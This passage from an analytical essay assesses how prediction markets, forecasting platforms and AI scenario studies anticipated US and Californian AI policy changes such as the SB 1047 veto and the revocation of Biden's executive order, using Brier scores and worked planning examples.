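The Kalshi results apply less well to long-range policy questions. Two-thirds of the prices were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more, so there is less evidence about prices in between, where most of the early SB 1047 prices fell. No price was from more than ten days before its market closed. Bürgi and colleagues also left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and those with a gap of more than 20 cents between the best offers to buy and sell. Smaller gaps still make a price slightly ambiguous. In one of their examples, a question about inflation in April 2025, a trader could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72, so the chance of Yes was anywhere from 28% to 32%.

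Among the contracts they kept, trading volume made little difference to accuracy. In the least traded fifth, a 20-cent contract was about 1.5 cents too expensive, compared with 1 cent in the most traded fifth. This comparison uses only each contract's last price, when traders often nearly knew the outcome, so a thinly traded market could still have been far off a month earlier. The median contract attracted $8,982 in trading, so Polymarket's SB 1047 market was not especially small even in late August, when its volume was $16,204.

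Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Forecasting every bill in 2024 at Newsom's usual veto rate would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't have helped predict whether he would veto SB 1047 in particular.

### The 2024 election markets

In *Prediction Markets?*, the political scientists Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets on four sites during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. They measured the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. On the eve of the election, that share was 93% on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

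This test is cruder than calibration. If an event happens, prices of 51 cents and 99 cents count equally as successes. A perfectly calibrated price of 60 cents will be on the wrong side 40% of the time, so a site with many close questions will look worse than one with easy questions. By this test, Polymarket's 46% for SB 1047 on 17 September was a success and its 57% in August was a failure, although both prices implied similar uncertainty.

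The sites also listed different kinds of questions. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), by a colleague of Clinton and Huang at Vanderbilt University, reports that the least accurate markets were on niche subjects, such as whether a candidate would use a particular word in a speech. After allowing for the type of question, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference between Kalshi and Polymarket, though PredictIt was still more accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate. This finding and the Kalshi results weaken Dean Ball's suggestion that too little trading explained the poor prices on SB 1047.

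Clinton and Huang also found that prices for the same contract differed between sites. On 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not add up to a dollar. Some of these gaps may have been too small to profit from after fees. Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer was 7% of P × (1 − P), with the price P in dollars, or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A trader who paid that fee on both contracts needed a gap of more than 3.5 cents to profit.

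Bürgi and colleagues credit Kalshi with calling the presidential election correctly, but that one result says very little about accuracy. Just before the vote, real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance, while Metaculus and Manifold gave him about 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. Suppose someone was 90% sure beforehand that the 50% forecast was the right one. After Trump's win, they should still be 88% sure:

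(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.88

### Federal AI rules in 2025

The AI policy questions below came up for decision in the United States after Trump revoked Biden's order. They include only questions with a surviving page that shows a probability, an outcome or both, so they are not a random sample. Most of the probabilities come from saved copies of web pages, whose dates were not chosen with scoring in mind. A forecast is scored only if it has a known date before the outcome and the outcome is confirmed.

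One Metaculus question was about whether the core of Biden's order would outlast the order itself. It could resolve Yes only if federal regulation at the end of 2025 imposed much the same reporting duties as the order, at the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These criteria appear in a copy of the question on Manifold, *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*.

On 27 January 2025, a week after the revocation, Metaculus still showed the 29.2% forecast for this question, with 34 forecasters. That seems high for duties whose legal basis Trump had just removed. Some forecasters may not have updated their estimates, or they may have expected the Commerce Department to keep the duties in a rule of its own.

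Metaculus's forecast had fallen to 5% by 1 November. That day, Metaculus also ran a one-day version of the question that included automated forecasters and weighted every forecast equally, and the result was 15%. The difference shows how much a platform's forecast can depend on who takes part and how the platform combines their estimates. Manifold's copy of the question was at 12% three days later.

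The answer was almost certainly No, but Metaculus' resolution is unconfirmed. Congress had not created such duties either. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* covered any federal law regulating AI before 2026, and the answer was No. *Forecasted Questions* shows that the group estimated a 1% chance on 5 December 2025, when Congress had less than four weeks left to pass such a law.

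Earlier forecasts gave federal legislation a much higher chance. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a 54% chance of legislation before 2026 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. In April 2025, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* showed a 34% chance of a national law before 2026 requiring safety evaluations or licences.

The Manifold figure deserves hardly any weight, because only four people had traded and the market's prices were inconsistent. They implied a 69% chance of a law before 2029 but a 66% chance before 2030, although any law in force before 2029 would also meet the later deadline.

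### The renamed AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute tested advanced AI models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Traders then disagreed about whether the new name counted as a shutdown in the Manifold market *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety Institute*, which required an announcement in 2025.

One person argued that the institute had ceased to exist, since its leadership had gone and its mission had changed. Another replied that much of the new centre's work was the same, including tests for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The market's creator had said that a budget from Congress with no money for the institute would count as a shutdown, but had not settled whether a name change would. In January 2026 a site moderator called the change a restructuring of the same organisation and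 resolved the market No, despite the objection that the new body was no longer about safety.

The moderator's reading fits the title better, since nobody had announced a shutdown. But a trader who correctly predicted that Trump would remove the word "safety" and replace the leadership could still have lost money. If the chance of outright closure was 10%, the chance of a renaming was 40%, and a moderator had a 30% chance of treating a renaming as a shutdown, the right price would have been 22%. More than half of that price would have come from uncertainty about how the moderator would rule. The market had 65 traders, more than most in this group, but no dated price from before the outcome has been found.

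### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. The new law, also by Scott Wiener, sets transparency rules for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025).

The closest market to the bill was Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which was broader because any new state law mainly about AI safety would count. It stood at 47% on 8 June 2025, with 12 traders, and resolved Yes on 4 October. The June price therefore had a Brier score of 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

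In June the legislature had not yet passed a qualifying bill, and we can't tell from the 47% price how likely traders thought it was to do so. If they thought Newsom would sign a bill with a probability of 85%, his usual rate, the price implied a 55% chance that one would reach him. If they gave him only a 50% chance of signing because he had vetoed SB 1047, it implied a 94% chance.

No known market covered Newsom's decision itself. As the session neared its end, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as watered down and designed not to alarm industry critics. The headline's "might" makes the prediction too vague to score. A forecaster who used Newsom's 2024 veto rate of nearly 16% as the probability of a veto would have scored about 0.02 on the Brier scale.

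The base rate therefore did badly on Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, and well on his second, SB 53. Giving both bills a 15% chance of a veto would have produced an average Brier score of 0.37. Neel Nanda gave SB 1047 an 80% chance, and applying that figure to both bills would have produced 0.34. Giving both 50% would have produced 0.25. To do much better, a forecaster had to see why the bills were different, and forecasters could see that SB 53 had weaker requirements before Newsom signed it.

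### The moratorium on state AI laws

Republicans in Congress meanwhile tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcement. This kind of budget bill is exempt from the filibuster, which a minority of senators can normally use to block legislation. But the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions extraneous to the budget. In June Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

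One trader on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) bet on No because passing the House version seemed to require overruling the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules. The bet won, but that obstacle had disappeared when the parliamentarian cleared Cruz's version, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025). Senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium days later, on 1 July.

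The 99-1 vote makes the result look easier to predict than it was. The White House's technology advisers and the largest technology companies had supported the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes several weeks of negotiation before the vote. Senators had little reason to support the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose.

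Vice-President J.D. Vance was the best-placed person to make a prediction. IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* quotes him in June as saying "I don't think that's going to make it in the final bill." He gave no probability, and a vice-president's public doubts can influence senators.

At least four forecasting questions covered the moratorium, but none has a known price from before the vote. They also counted different things:

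- Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) accepted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal funding, and needed only the Senate to pass it.
- Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025) required at least five years and the president's signature.
- The Manifold market described above was about the House provision, and a trader asked whether Cruz's version would count.
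- Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) accepted a penalty so severe that no state would regulate. Its creator ruled on 27 June that $500 million per state was too little and that $40 billion might be enough.

The Metaculus question opened on 30 June, the day before the vote. Its spot score counted only the forecast standing on 4 July, when Trump signed the bill without the moratorium, so anyone who had read the news by then could have earned a nearly perfect score.

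### Two scores from 2025

| Question | Source and date | Chance of Yes | Participants | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on AI cybersecurity before 2026 | Metaculus, 20 October 2024 | 54% | – | Unconfirmed | – |
| Reporting duties at the end of 2025 | Metaculus, 27 January 2025 | 29.2% | 34 | Unconfirmed | – |
| Same | Metaculus, 1 November 2025 | 5% | 43 | Unconfirmed | – |
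| Same, one-day rerun | Metaculus, 1 November 2025 | 15% | 106 | Unconfirmed | – |
| Same, copy | Manifold, 4 November 2025 | 12% | 18 | Unconfirmed | – |
| National AI safety law before 2026 | Manifold, 5 April 2025 | 34% | 4 | Unconfirmed | – |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold, 8 June 2025 | 47% | 12 | Yes | 0.28 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, 5 December 2025 | 1% | – | No | 0.0001 |
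| AI Safety Institute shutdown announced in 2025 | Manifold, no dated price | – | 65 | No, disputed | – |
| Moratorium by 14 July 2025 | Manifold, no price before the vote | – | 61 | No | – |
| Moratorium of five years or more | Metaculus, no price before the vote | – | 19 | No | – |

The two scores can't be meaningfully averaged, because one forecast was made nearly four months before the outcome and the other less than four weeks before. The three unconfirmed federal questions are more suggestive. If all three resolve No, as seems likely, their earliest forecasts will have averaged 39% for events that didn't happen. That would fit the tendency to overbet Yes, but the questions are far from independent, since inaction by Congress would explain most of the result.

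### The December 2025 order and the questions for 2026

The defeat in Congress led the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, to make a more successful prediction. It predicted in autumn 2025 that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. On 11 December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* calls the prediction partially resolved.

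Calling the prediction half fulfilled is slightly generous, because the order does not ban state laws, and according to the page this distinction will matter for grading. The prediction was also much less likely to come true than it first appears, because it required two events. If an order had a 70% chance of being issued, and the Supreme Court then had a 10% chance of striking it down within the year, the whole prediction had a 7% chance. The report gave no probability, so the prediction cannot be given a Brier score even after its outcome is settled.

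Trump's order could not settle a related Manifold market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, which requires Congress to pass a law that overrides state AI rules. In November, the market's creator had clarified that executive orders would not count. The market's probability fell from 38% that month to 24% in March 2026, when Manifold showed only 13 traders.

Other questions for 2026 concern new federal safety rules, which would partly reverse the policy of early 2025.

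| Question | Latest known forecast | Chance of Yes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law overriding state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | Manifold, 24 March 2026 | 24% | 13 |
| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 21% | 820 |
| Mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus, 1 November 2025 | 25% | 108 |
| Presidential action on pre-release review before 2027 | Kalshi, about 9 May 2026 | 55% | – |

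The second question has by far the most forecasters. Manifold users gave qualifying action a 23% chance in early February, and Metaculus users gave it 21% in late July. With no qualifying action and a constant monthly risk, the chance should have fallen from 23% to about 12% by late July, because more than half of the time between early February and the deadline had passed. If the two sites' users think alike, the 21% forecast therefore implies that they had come to see action as nearly twice as likely per month.

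In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of AI models before their release. Kalshi's contract on a presidential action creating such a review rose from 37% to 66% on 5 May and fell to 48% the next day, according to Octagon AI (2026), which publishes automated reports on Kalshi markets. Octagon AI attributes both moves partly to the same voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, so its explanations are less reliable than its price data.

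By about 9 May, Kalshi traders put the chance of action at 18% before June, 38% before July and 55% before 2027. These prices implied a 24% chance of action in June if nothing happened in May, but only a 27% chance from July to December if nothing happened by the end of June. Traders evidently thought that if the president didn't act soon, he probably wouldn't act at all.

The first two deadlines have passed, but their resolutions are unconfirmed. In July, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* listed a "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower forecast. Kalshi's rules require that the president establish or direct a federal review of models before their public release, so an order that only encouraged voluntary testing might not count.

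## What AI scenario studies said about governance before the events

The questions in the last section each covered one event, while a scenario study describes one or more whole futures, usually without probabilities. Researchers had published several AI scenario studies before September 2024, and most of the futures they describe have weak regulation. Weak regulation is different from a reversal, in which a government adopts a rule and then withdraws it.

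A company that expects no rules can ignore compliance, but one that expects a rule to be adopted and then withdrawn has to decide whether to build a reporting system it may need for only a year. A scenario with weak regulation throughout fits the veto of SB 1047 well enough, but not the revocation of Biden's order, the only one of the three decisions that undid a rule in force.

Only studies published before the decisions can be tested against them, which excludes *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors released in April 2025. In October 2023, the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) summarised five scenarios in the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, prepared for the Bletchley summit. The full version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, is dated January 2024, but Digital Policy Alert says it was published on 28 April 2025.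 A later GO-Science update also gives 2025 in one place but refers to an "April 2024 report" in another. The October paper is therefore the fair one to test. The full report helps explain the thinking behind the scenarios, but it may have reached the public too late to warn anyone.

### What the authors wanted scenarios for

The UK Government paper states that "Scenarios are not predictions." GO-Science wanted officials to use them to test policies. Its full report recommends choosing a desirable future and working back to the steps that would lead there ("backcasting"), checking how a policy performs in each scenario ("stress-testing"), and exposing plans to sudden shocks.

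To leave room for these exercises, GO-Science wrote the scenarios "policy off", meaning the UK government introduces no new policy in any of them. GO-Science said it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. A future's absence from the set therefore doesn't mean GO-Science considered it unlikely.

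The October paper also criticises quantitative forecasts as "a limited tool" that can miss the effects of legislation, organisational culture and public acceptance. This is a fair criticism of a forecast of computing power, for example. However, GO-Science's own scenarios also omit new legislation, though for a better reason.

Korinek (2023) wrote *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* for economic policymakers in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. According to the editor's letter in that issue, he recommends scenario planning because AI is inherently unpredictable. He advises governments to prepare reforms for several scenarios and revise them as events unfold.

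In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo tried instead to write the most realistic detailed future he could. He wrote it for a workshop while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and posted it on 6 August 2021. He thought that serious discussion of AI was too abstract, and that most stories about the future were unrealistic because their authors chose an ending first and arranged events to reach it. Writing out a concrete sequence of events could also show that a possibility was more or less plausible than it had seemed.

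In an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he defended this method as a complement to ordinary forecasting, not a substitute. He said that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims.

Kokotajlo was trying to be realistic, so readers can reasonably check his story against events. A fairer test of GO-Science's five futures is whether an official who used them as intended would have had to think about a rule being withdrawn, not whether the futures came true.

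### The same questions put to each study

Korinek's scenarios depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. His timings and probabilities in the table come from JVI's October 2024 lecture slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, which refer to his article.

| Question | GO-Science, October 2023 | Korinek, December 2023 | Kokotajlo, August 2021 |
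|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test policies in difficult futures | Prepare economic reforms | Write the most plausible detailed future |
| Horizon | 2030 | About 20 years | 2022 to 2026 |
| Regulation | No new government intervention, by design | A response to prepare, not a feature that defines a scenario | Patchy rules on AI propaganda by 2026 |
| Can rules be withdrawn? | It never happens | Not a defining feature | It never happens |
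| Does an election or change of government matter? | No | Not a defining feature | One election mentioned, with no effect on AI rules |
| Does international cooperation weaken? | Weak or weakening in four scenarios, improving in one | Not a defining feature | The US and China fight over chips |
| Dates | Approximate, such as "late 2020s" | AGI within 3–5 years, within 20 years, or neither | Year by year |
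| Probabilities | None | More than 10% for each scenario | None |

None of the three authors described a government that adopts an AI rule and later repeals it, and none made AI policy depend on who wins an election. The omission counts more against Kokotajlo, who could have included a repeal, than against GO-Science, which deliberately excluded new policy.

### Five futures without new policy

GO-Science built its scenarios from five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The team combined workshops with general morphological analysis, which involves listing the possible values of each variable and finding combinations that fit together. The full report scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every variable. These scales allow 3,125 combinations (5⁵), and the team developed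 five of those combinations into scenarios.

The October paper has no separate scale for regulation, which it discusses under geopolitics as one of many things that might affect developers. The safety scale mostly measures whether AI systems behave as intended, whatever the law requires. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, safety scores 5 because a few large companies keep tight control of their products, and global cooperation scores 1 because countries race each other.

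The GO-Science scenarios score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for global cooperation. GO-Science had left out the favourable futures, so low scores were to be expected whatever it believed about the next summit. The scores are therefore not evidence that it foresaw what happened in Paris.

"Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" comes closest to describing a reversal. In the October version, governments and leading companies spend the 2020s declaring that they will cooperate on safe AI, and make some progress on safety measures. Then a company releases a system that appears to be AGI. It passes the agreed checks, but experts doubt the checks are good enough, and in 2030 a new "dash for AI" begins as countries and companies compete for position.

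That sequence resembles the shift from safety at Bletchley to investment in Paris, but the timing and cause differ. In the scenario, cooperation falters at the end of the decade because of a technical breakthrough, and nobody repeals the agreed checks. In reality, the emphasis had changed by February 2025, and the United States refused to sign in good part because its new president disliked global governance.

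The scenarios also differed from events in where they placed the main divisions. In "AI 'Wild West'", cooperation is hard because approaches differ between blocs, and the full report adds that democracies might agree with each other but not with other countries. At the Paris summit, China signed the declaration, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. An official who had used this scenario to plan for the summit would have prepared for disagreement with China and might have assumed US support.

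The full report contains one hint of deregulation. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", strict rules slow automation in industries such as construction. As other countries change their rules, those industries ask the UK to do the same. The scenario shows one government's decision putting pressure on another's, but the rules govern particular industries and don't impose duties on AI developers, and the scenario ends before the UK responds.

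GO-Science also listed "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario, fifteen in all. The revocation and the Paris summit both happened that year. The turning points include a shortage of advanced chips, a medical breakthrough and a collapse in AI investment, but no law, election or summit. GO-Science mentioned elections elsewhere in the report as targets for AI-generated disinformation, but not as occasions when a country's AI policy might change.

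In two passages, the authors raised points relevant to the later reversals. One cites the Paris climate agreement, which the United States left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, as an example of how cooperation depends on a few important countries. The authors did not ask whether an American commitment on AI would be any more durable. The other describes a "wildcard", a radical outcome they considered possible but unlikely by 2030, in which competing states disregard safety and sustainability to focus on building capability. Critics of the Paris AI summit made roughly the same complaint about safety.

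The October paper's list of possible ways to reduce risk includes a reporting duty like the one Biden ordered that same month. An official could have usefully tested the design of such a rule against each of the five scenarios, for example by asking whether it would still work if anyone could download powerful models for free. But nothing in the scenarios would have prompted the official to ask whether the next government would keep the rule.

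In June 2026, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced the set with five new scenarios, using six critical uncertainties instead of five. GO-Science attributed the change to large increases in AI capabilities, investment and adoption, and "dramatic shifts in geopolitics" since 2023. The new set came far too late to count in this test, but it suggests that GO-Science thought geopolitics had changed more than its first set allowed for.

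### One history, written a year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote an account of 2022, assumed that everything in it had happened, and then wrote 2023 on that basis, continuing in the same way to 2026. The probability of the whole story is therefore a product:

P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × … × P(2026 | 2022 to 2025)

If each year's account had a 50% chance of being right given the years before it, the full five-year story would have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

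In Kokotajlo's entry for 2024, political campaigns use AI to craft persuasive messages "in the lead-up to Harris' election". Kamala Harris did become the Democratic candidate, which was far from certain in August 2021, but she lost. The entries for 2025 and 2026 build on the earlier ones, so they take place in a world where she had won. The story therefore could not include a Republican president cancelling Democratic AI policies, even if Kokotajlo had been sure that a Republican president would do so.

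Suppose a writer in 2021 gave the Democrats a 55% chance of winning in 2024 and thought a Republican winner would be 90% likely to repeal the outgoing president's AI rules. Assuming there were rules to repeal and a Democrat would keep them, the chance of repeal would be about 41%. But a single story that follows the more likely winner would contain no repeal. The writer could add a second story in which the Republican wins, but doing this for every election or other event that could go either way would double the work each time.

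Kokotajlo's story contains no federal AI order for a new president to revoke. By 2026 in the story, various countries have rules against AI-powered propaganda, but the rules have gaps and are often poorly enforced. A rule might cover Facebook but not The New York Times, or advertisers but not political campaigns. Polarised online communities have gridlocked the American government and many others. The rules concern propaganda, whereas SB 1047 and Biden's order addressed dangerous capabilities.

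The order's reporting duty would have had little effect in the scenario, because the largest training run in the 2024 entry uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the order's general threshold. If Kokotajlo had considered such a rule in 2021, he might have concluded that it would apply to nobody before the election.

Many readers regard the story as a remarkable success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then concedes a few misses. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. The correct predictions were mainly about technology: chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and then AI agents and assistants. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had worked out the obvious next step at each stage and had been rather lucky with the exact years.

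Scenario writers could predict much of AI's technical progress by extending the trend, because each advance built on the one before. AI policy had no such obvious next step. The 2023 executive order could be repealed, and a writer who projected a trend towards more regulation would have been wrong by January 2025.

Kokotajlo's explanation of his largest miss points to the same difficulty. He had expected AI to split the internet into left and right territories, each with its own software. He said that many technology companies openly leaned left in 2021 and moderated content accordingly, and that he had assumed this would continue. Instead, the practice became unfashionable, and some companies "switched sides and supported Donald Trump". Some of Trump's new backers in the industry had also attacked the computing thresholds in Biden's order, so the political change Kokotajlo missed was part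 of the background to the order's repeal.

### Scenarios that vary only the technology

Korinek's three scenarios differ in how fast AI advances. In "business as usual", AI raises productivity much as the internet did. In the other two, AGI arrives either gradually over 20 years or rapidly within three to five. He examined what each would mean for growth and wages. He treats governments as readers who must prepare for these outcomes, and he does not distinguish the scenarios by governments' AI rules.

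Korinek gives each of his three scenarios a chance of more than 10%, so if they are mutually exclusive, any one of them could have a chance of anywhere from just over 10% to just under 80%. The veto and the revocation don't help to choose between the scenarios, because either could happen in all three. A finance ministry could still have used the scenarios to plan for unemployment, as Korinek intended.

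Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the state a much larger role in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 for national security reasons. The government would then control the most powerful AI by helping to build it, and rules for private developers would matter less. Trump's repeal of the reporting requirements is compatible with this prediction, since a president can abolish a rule for companies and later start a government project.

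### One-year outlooks

Annual outlooks fall between scenario studies and probabilistic forecasts as evidence. Like scenario studies, they usually lack probabilities, but their authors intend them as predictions, and the short deadline makes them easier to check.

In January 2024 the consultancy Eurasia Group ranked "Ungoverned AI" fourth among its top risks for the year. It expected regulatory efforts to falter and technology companies to remain largely unconstrained, partly because governments and companies would be tempted to abandon non-binding agreements as the commercial and geopolitical rewards of AI grew. Of the scenarios in the table, this one most clearly describes how a reversal could happen.

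Events in 2024 only partly matched the prediction. Newsom's veto fit it well, but the European Union's AI Act entered into force that August, more companies made safety commitments in Seoul, and American agencies met nearly all of the deadlines in Biden's order. Trump revoked the order 20 days after the year covered by the outlook ended. Because Eurasia Group had predicted a general condition, a grader could defend either excluding the revocation or counting the prediction as correct but slightly late.

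In October 2023, the State of AI Report predicted that the next twelve months would bring limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments, and a year later it marked this prediction as correct. That seems fair, since the Bletchley and Seoul commitments were voluntary. The main evidence against it is the Council of Europe's legally binding AI convention, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed in September 2024, although it was not yet in force.

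The prediction of limited progress within a year was also fairly safe, because international agreements usually take years to negotiate. A forecaster could reasonably have given it a probability of 85% or 90%. It would have come true whether governments kept their existing commitments or dropped them, so it did not predict a reversal. Of the reversals, only the veto of SB 1047 fell within the twelve months, which ended before the presidential election, and it concerned a state bill rather than global governance. The report's later prediction that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order was much riskier, because it specified a particular act by a particular president.

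## Comparing the forecasts with the scenarios

Comparing a market price from September 2024 with a scenario from October 2023 mostly measures how much happened in between. When Polymarket's traders cut SB 1047's chances to 20%, both houses had passed the bill's final text and Newsom had voiced his doubts. GO-Science's scenario team knew none of this, since Wiener did not introduce the bill until February 2024.

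A fair comparison needs forecasts and scenarios of about the same age. It also needs tests besides probability scores, because scenario writers weren't trying to produce good probabilities. Two such tests are whether anyone described the event beforehand and whether a planner could have used the description in time.

### Matching the horizons

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) wrote in the Foreign Affairs article *A Better Crystal Ball* that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. Tetlock, a psychologist, had led the winning team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's questions mostly concerned events more than a month but less than a year ahead. GO-Science's October 2023 paper was about 2030, but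 all three decisions came within 16 months of its publication. They therefore fell early in the period it covered and near the limit of how far ahead forecasters can usually predict.

The closest match in date is between Metaculus' question on revoking Biden's order, which opened on 19 January 2024, and two scenario studies, GO-Science's full report from the same month and Korinek's article from December 2023. The forecasters still had a slight advantage, because Trump promised on 2 December 2023 to repeal the order. That was before the Metaculus question opened, but too late for GO-Science's October paper and probably for Korinek's article.

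The 88.5% that Metaculus showed at the end doesn't belong in this comparison, because it almost certainly dates from after the election. The estimated average of 60% before the election does. A forecast from the question's first days would be better still, and Metaculus set the spot-scoring time at 22 January 2024, so its records should contain one. If the community's score of 8.0 were that spot score, and not an average over the question's life, the forecast on that day would have been 53%:

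p = 2^(0.08 − 1) ≈ 0.53

### Probability scores

A 60% forecast of the revocation gets a Brier score of 0.16, and a 53% forecast gets 0.22. Both are better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get, though the second is only slightly better. The scenario studies can't be scored this way because none gave a probability for repeal.

Counting scenarios does not give a probability. Cooperation is weak or weakening in four of GO-Science's five scenarios, but that is not an 80% forecast. Adding a sixth scenario with strong cooperation would lower the share to 67%, even though nothing in the world had changed. GO-Science also wrote in its 2026 update that the future might combine elements of all the scenarios, whereas their probabilities can add up to 100% only if the scenarios exclude one another.

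The same applies to an event that appears in no scenario. Treating the missing repeal as a 0% forecast would give GO-Science a Brier score of 1 and a baseline score of minus infinity, an unreasonable penalty for leaving a subject out. Forecasters do better on this test only because no one else made forecasts that could be scored.

### Who described the events beforehand

| Event | Earliest known forecast question | Closest scenario |
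|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Manifold, February 2024 | Weak regulation, but no vetoed bill |
| Revocation of the order | Metaculus, 19 January 2024 | None |
| Less emphasis on safety in Paris | Manifold, before the summit's postponement | GO-Science's "Knife Edge", with a race in 2030 |
| US refusal to sign | None known | None |
| UK refusal to sign | None known | None |

Forecasters clearly did better on the first two events, but in both cases the news had given them the idea. Mowshowitz opened his market in the month Wiener introduced the bill, and Metaculus posted its question on repeal seven weeks after Trump promised it. GO-Science would have had to imagine a repeal unprompted. Its October paper for the UK government also warned that it did not offer a full picture of international policy activity, so some of its gap on governance was a stated limit.

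Some questions also drew too few people to produce much of a forecast. Only two people answered Metaculus' *Will the FLOPs thresholds outlined in the US Executive Order* (2024), about whether officials would update the order's computing thresholds. Their combined score was −97.9, about the score for giving the right answer a 25% chance. The Manifold market on Paris had ten traders.

Unasked questions are a bigger problem because they don't affect anyone's score. CSET's *Future Indices* quotes Tetlock, Scoblic and the psychologist Barbara Mellers on one cause: questions specific enough to resolve cleanly leave no room for "big" ones. That explains why nobody wrote a good question about the summit's emphasis, but not why nobody asked about a British refusal to sign, which would have been easy to define. AI Impacts reports that the tournament's organisers picked questions for which a reasonable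 answer lay between 10% and 90%. This helps tell good forecasters from bad ones, but it excludes events that look nearly impossible, as a British refusal may have looked in autumn 2024.

A crude correction is to score every unasked question as a 50% forecast. Metaculus' average forecasts score about 0.18 on the veto and 0.16 on the revocation, for an average of 0.17. Adding the three unasked Paris questions at 0.25 each raises the average to 0.22. Even 0.22 may be too favorable, since a sensible forecast of the British refusal would have scored much worse than 0.25.

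### What a planner could have done, and when

Suppose that in January 2024 an American AI company had to report its training runs under Biden's order. A permanent reporting system would cost $2 million. The company could instead make do with a temporary process for $0.5 million, and build the permanent system later if the duties survived. If p is the chance that they disappear first, the temporary process is the cheaper choice on average when

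0.5 + (1 − p) × 2 < 2, so p > 0.25

Both 53% and 60% are well above that, if repeal would end the duties. The company would have made the same choice at 88.5%, so the accuracy forecasters gained after the election would not have changed its decision. The gain also came too late, because the company would have spent the money by the time Kalshi opened its market on the order, 72 days before Trump revoked it.

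The other forecasts gave less notice. Polymarket's price on SB 1047 moved decisively towards a veto 12 days before Newsom's decision, and the leaked draft of the Paris declaration gave about a week's warning of an American refusal to sign. This was enough time to rewrite a press statement or speech, but hardly enough to change a compliance programme.

A scenario that included repeal could have prompted the company to think of the temporary process, but the company would also have needed the probability of repeal to judge whether the process was worth choosing.

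Some precautions required neither forecasts nor scenarios. In November 2024 Clifford Chance reported that more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to put the US AI Safety Institute into law that year. The signatories only had to notice that the institute's future might depend on one president's order. A statute would have protected the institute if that order were repealed, whether the chance of repeal was 20% or 80%.

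The best evidence that the scenarios were useful is that officials kept asking for them. GO-Science wrote in 2026 that the first set had been "used widely across government" and was "in regular demand". This shows that officials thought the scenarios were worth their time, but not that their policies improved. Still, the scenarios could have helped an official stress-test a British rule, whereas the price of a contract on a Californian bill could not.

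### Three simple rules

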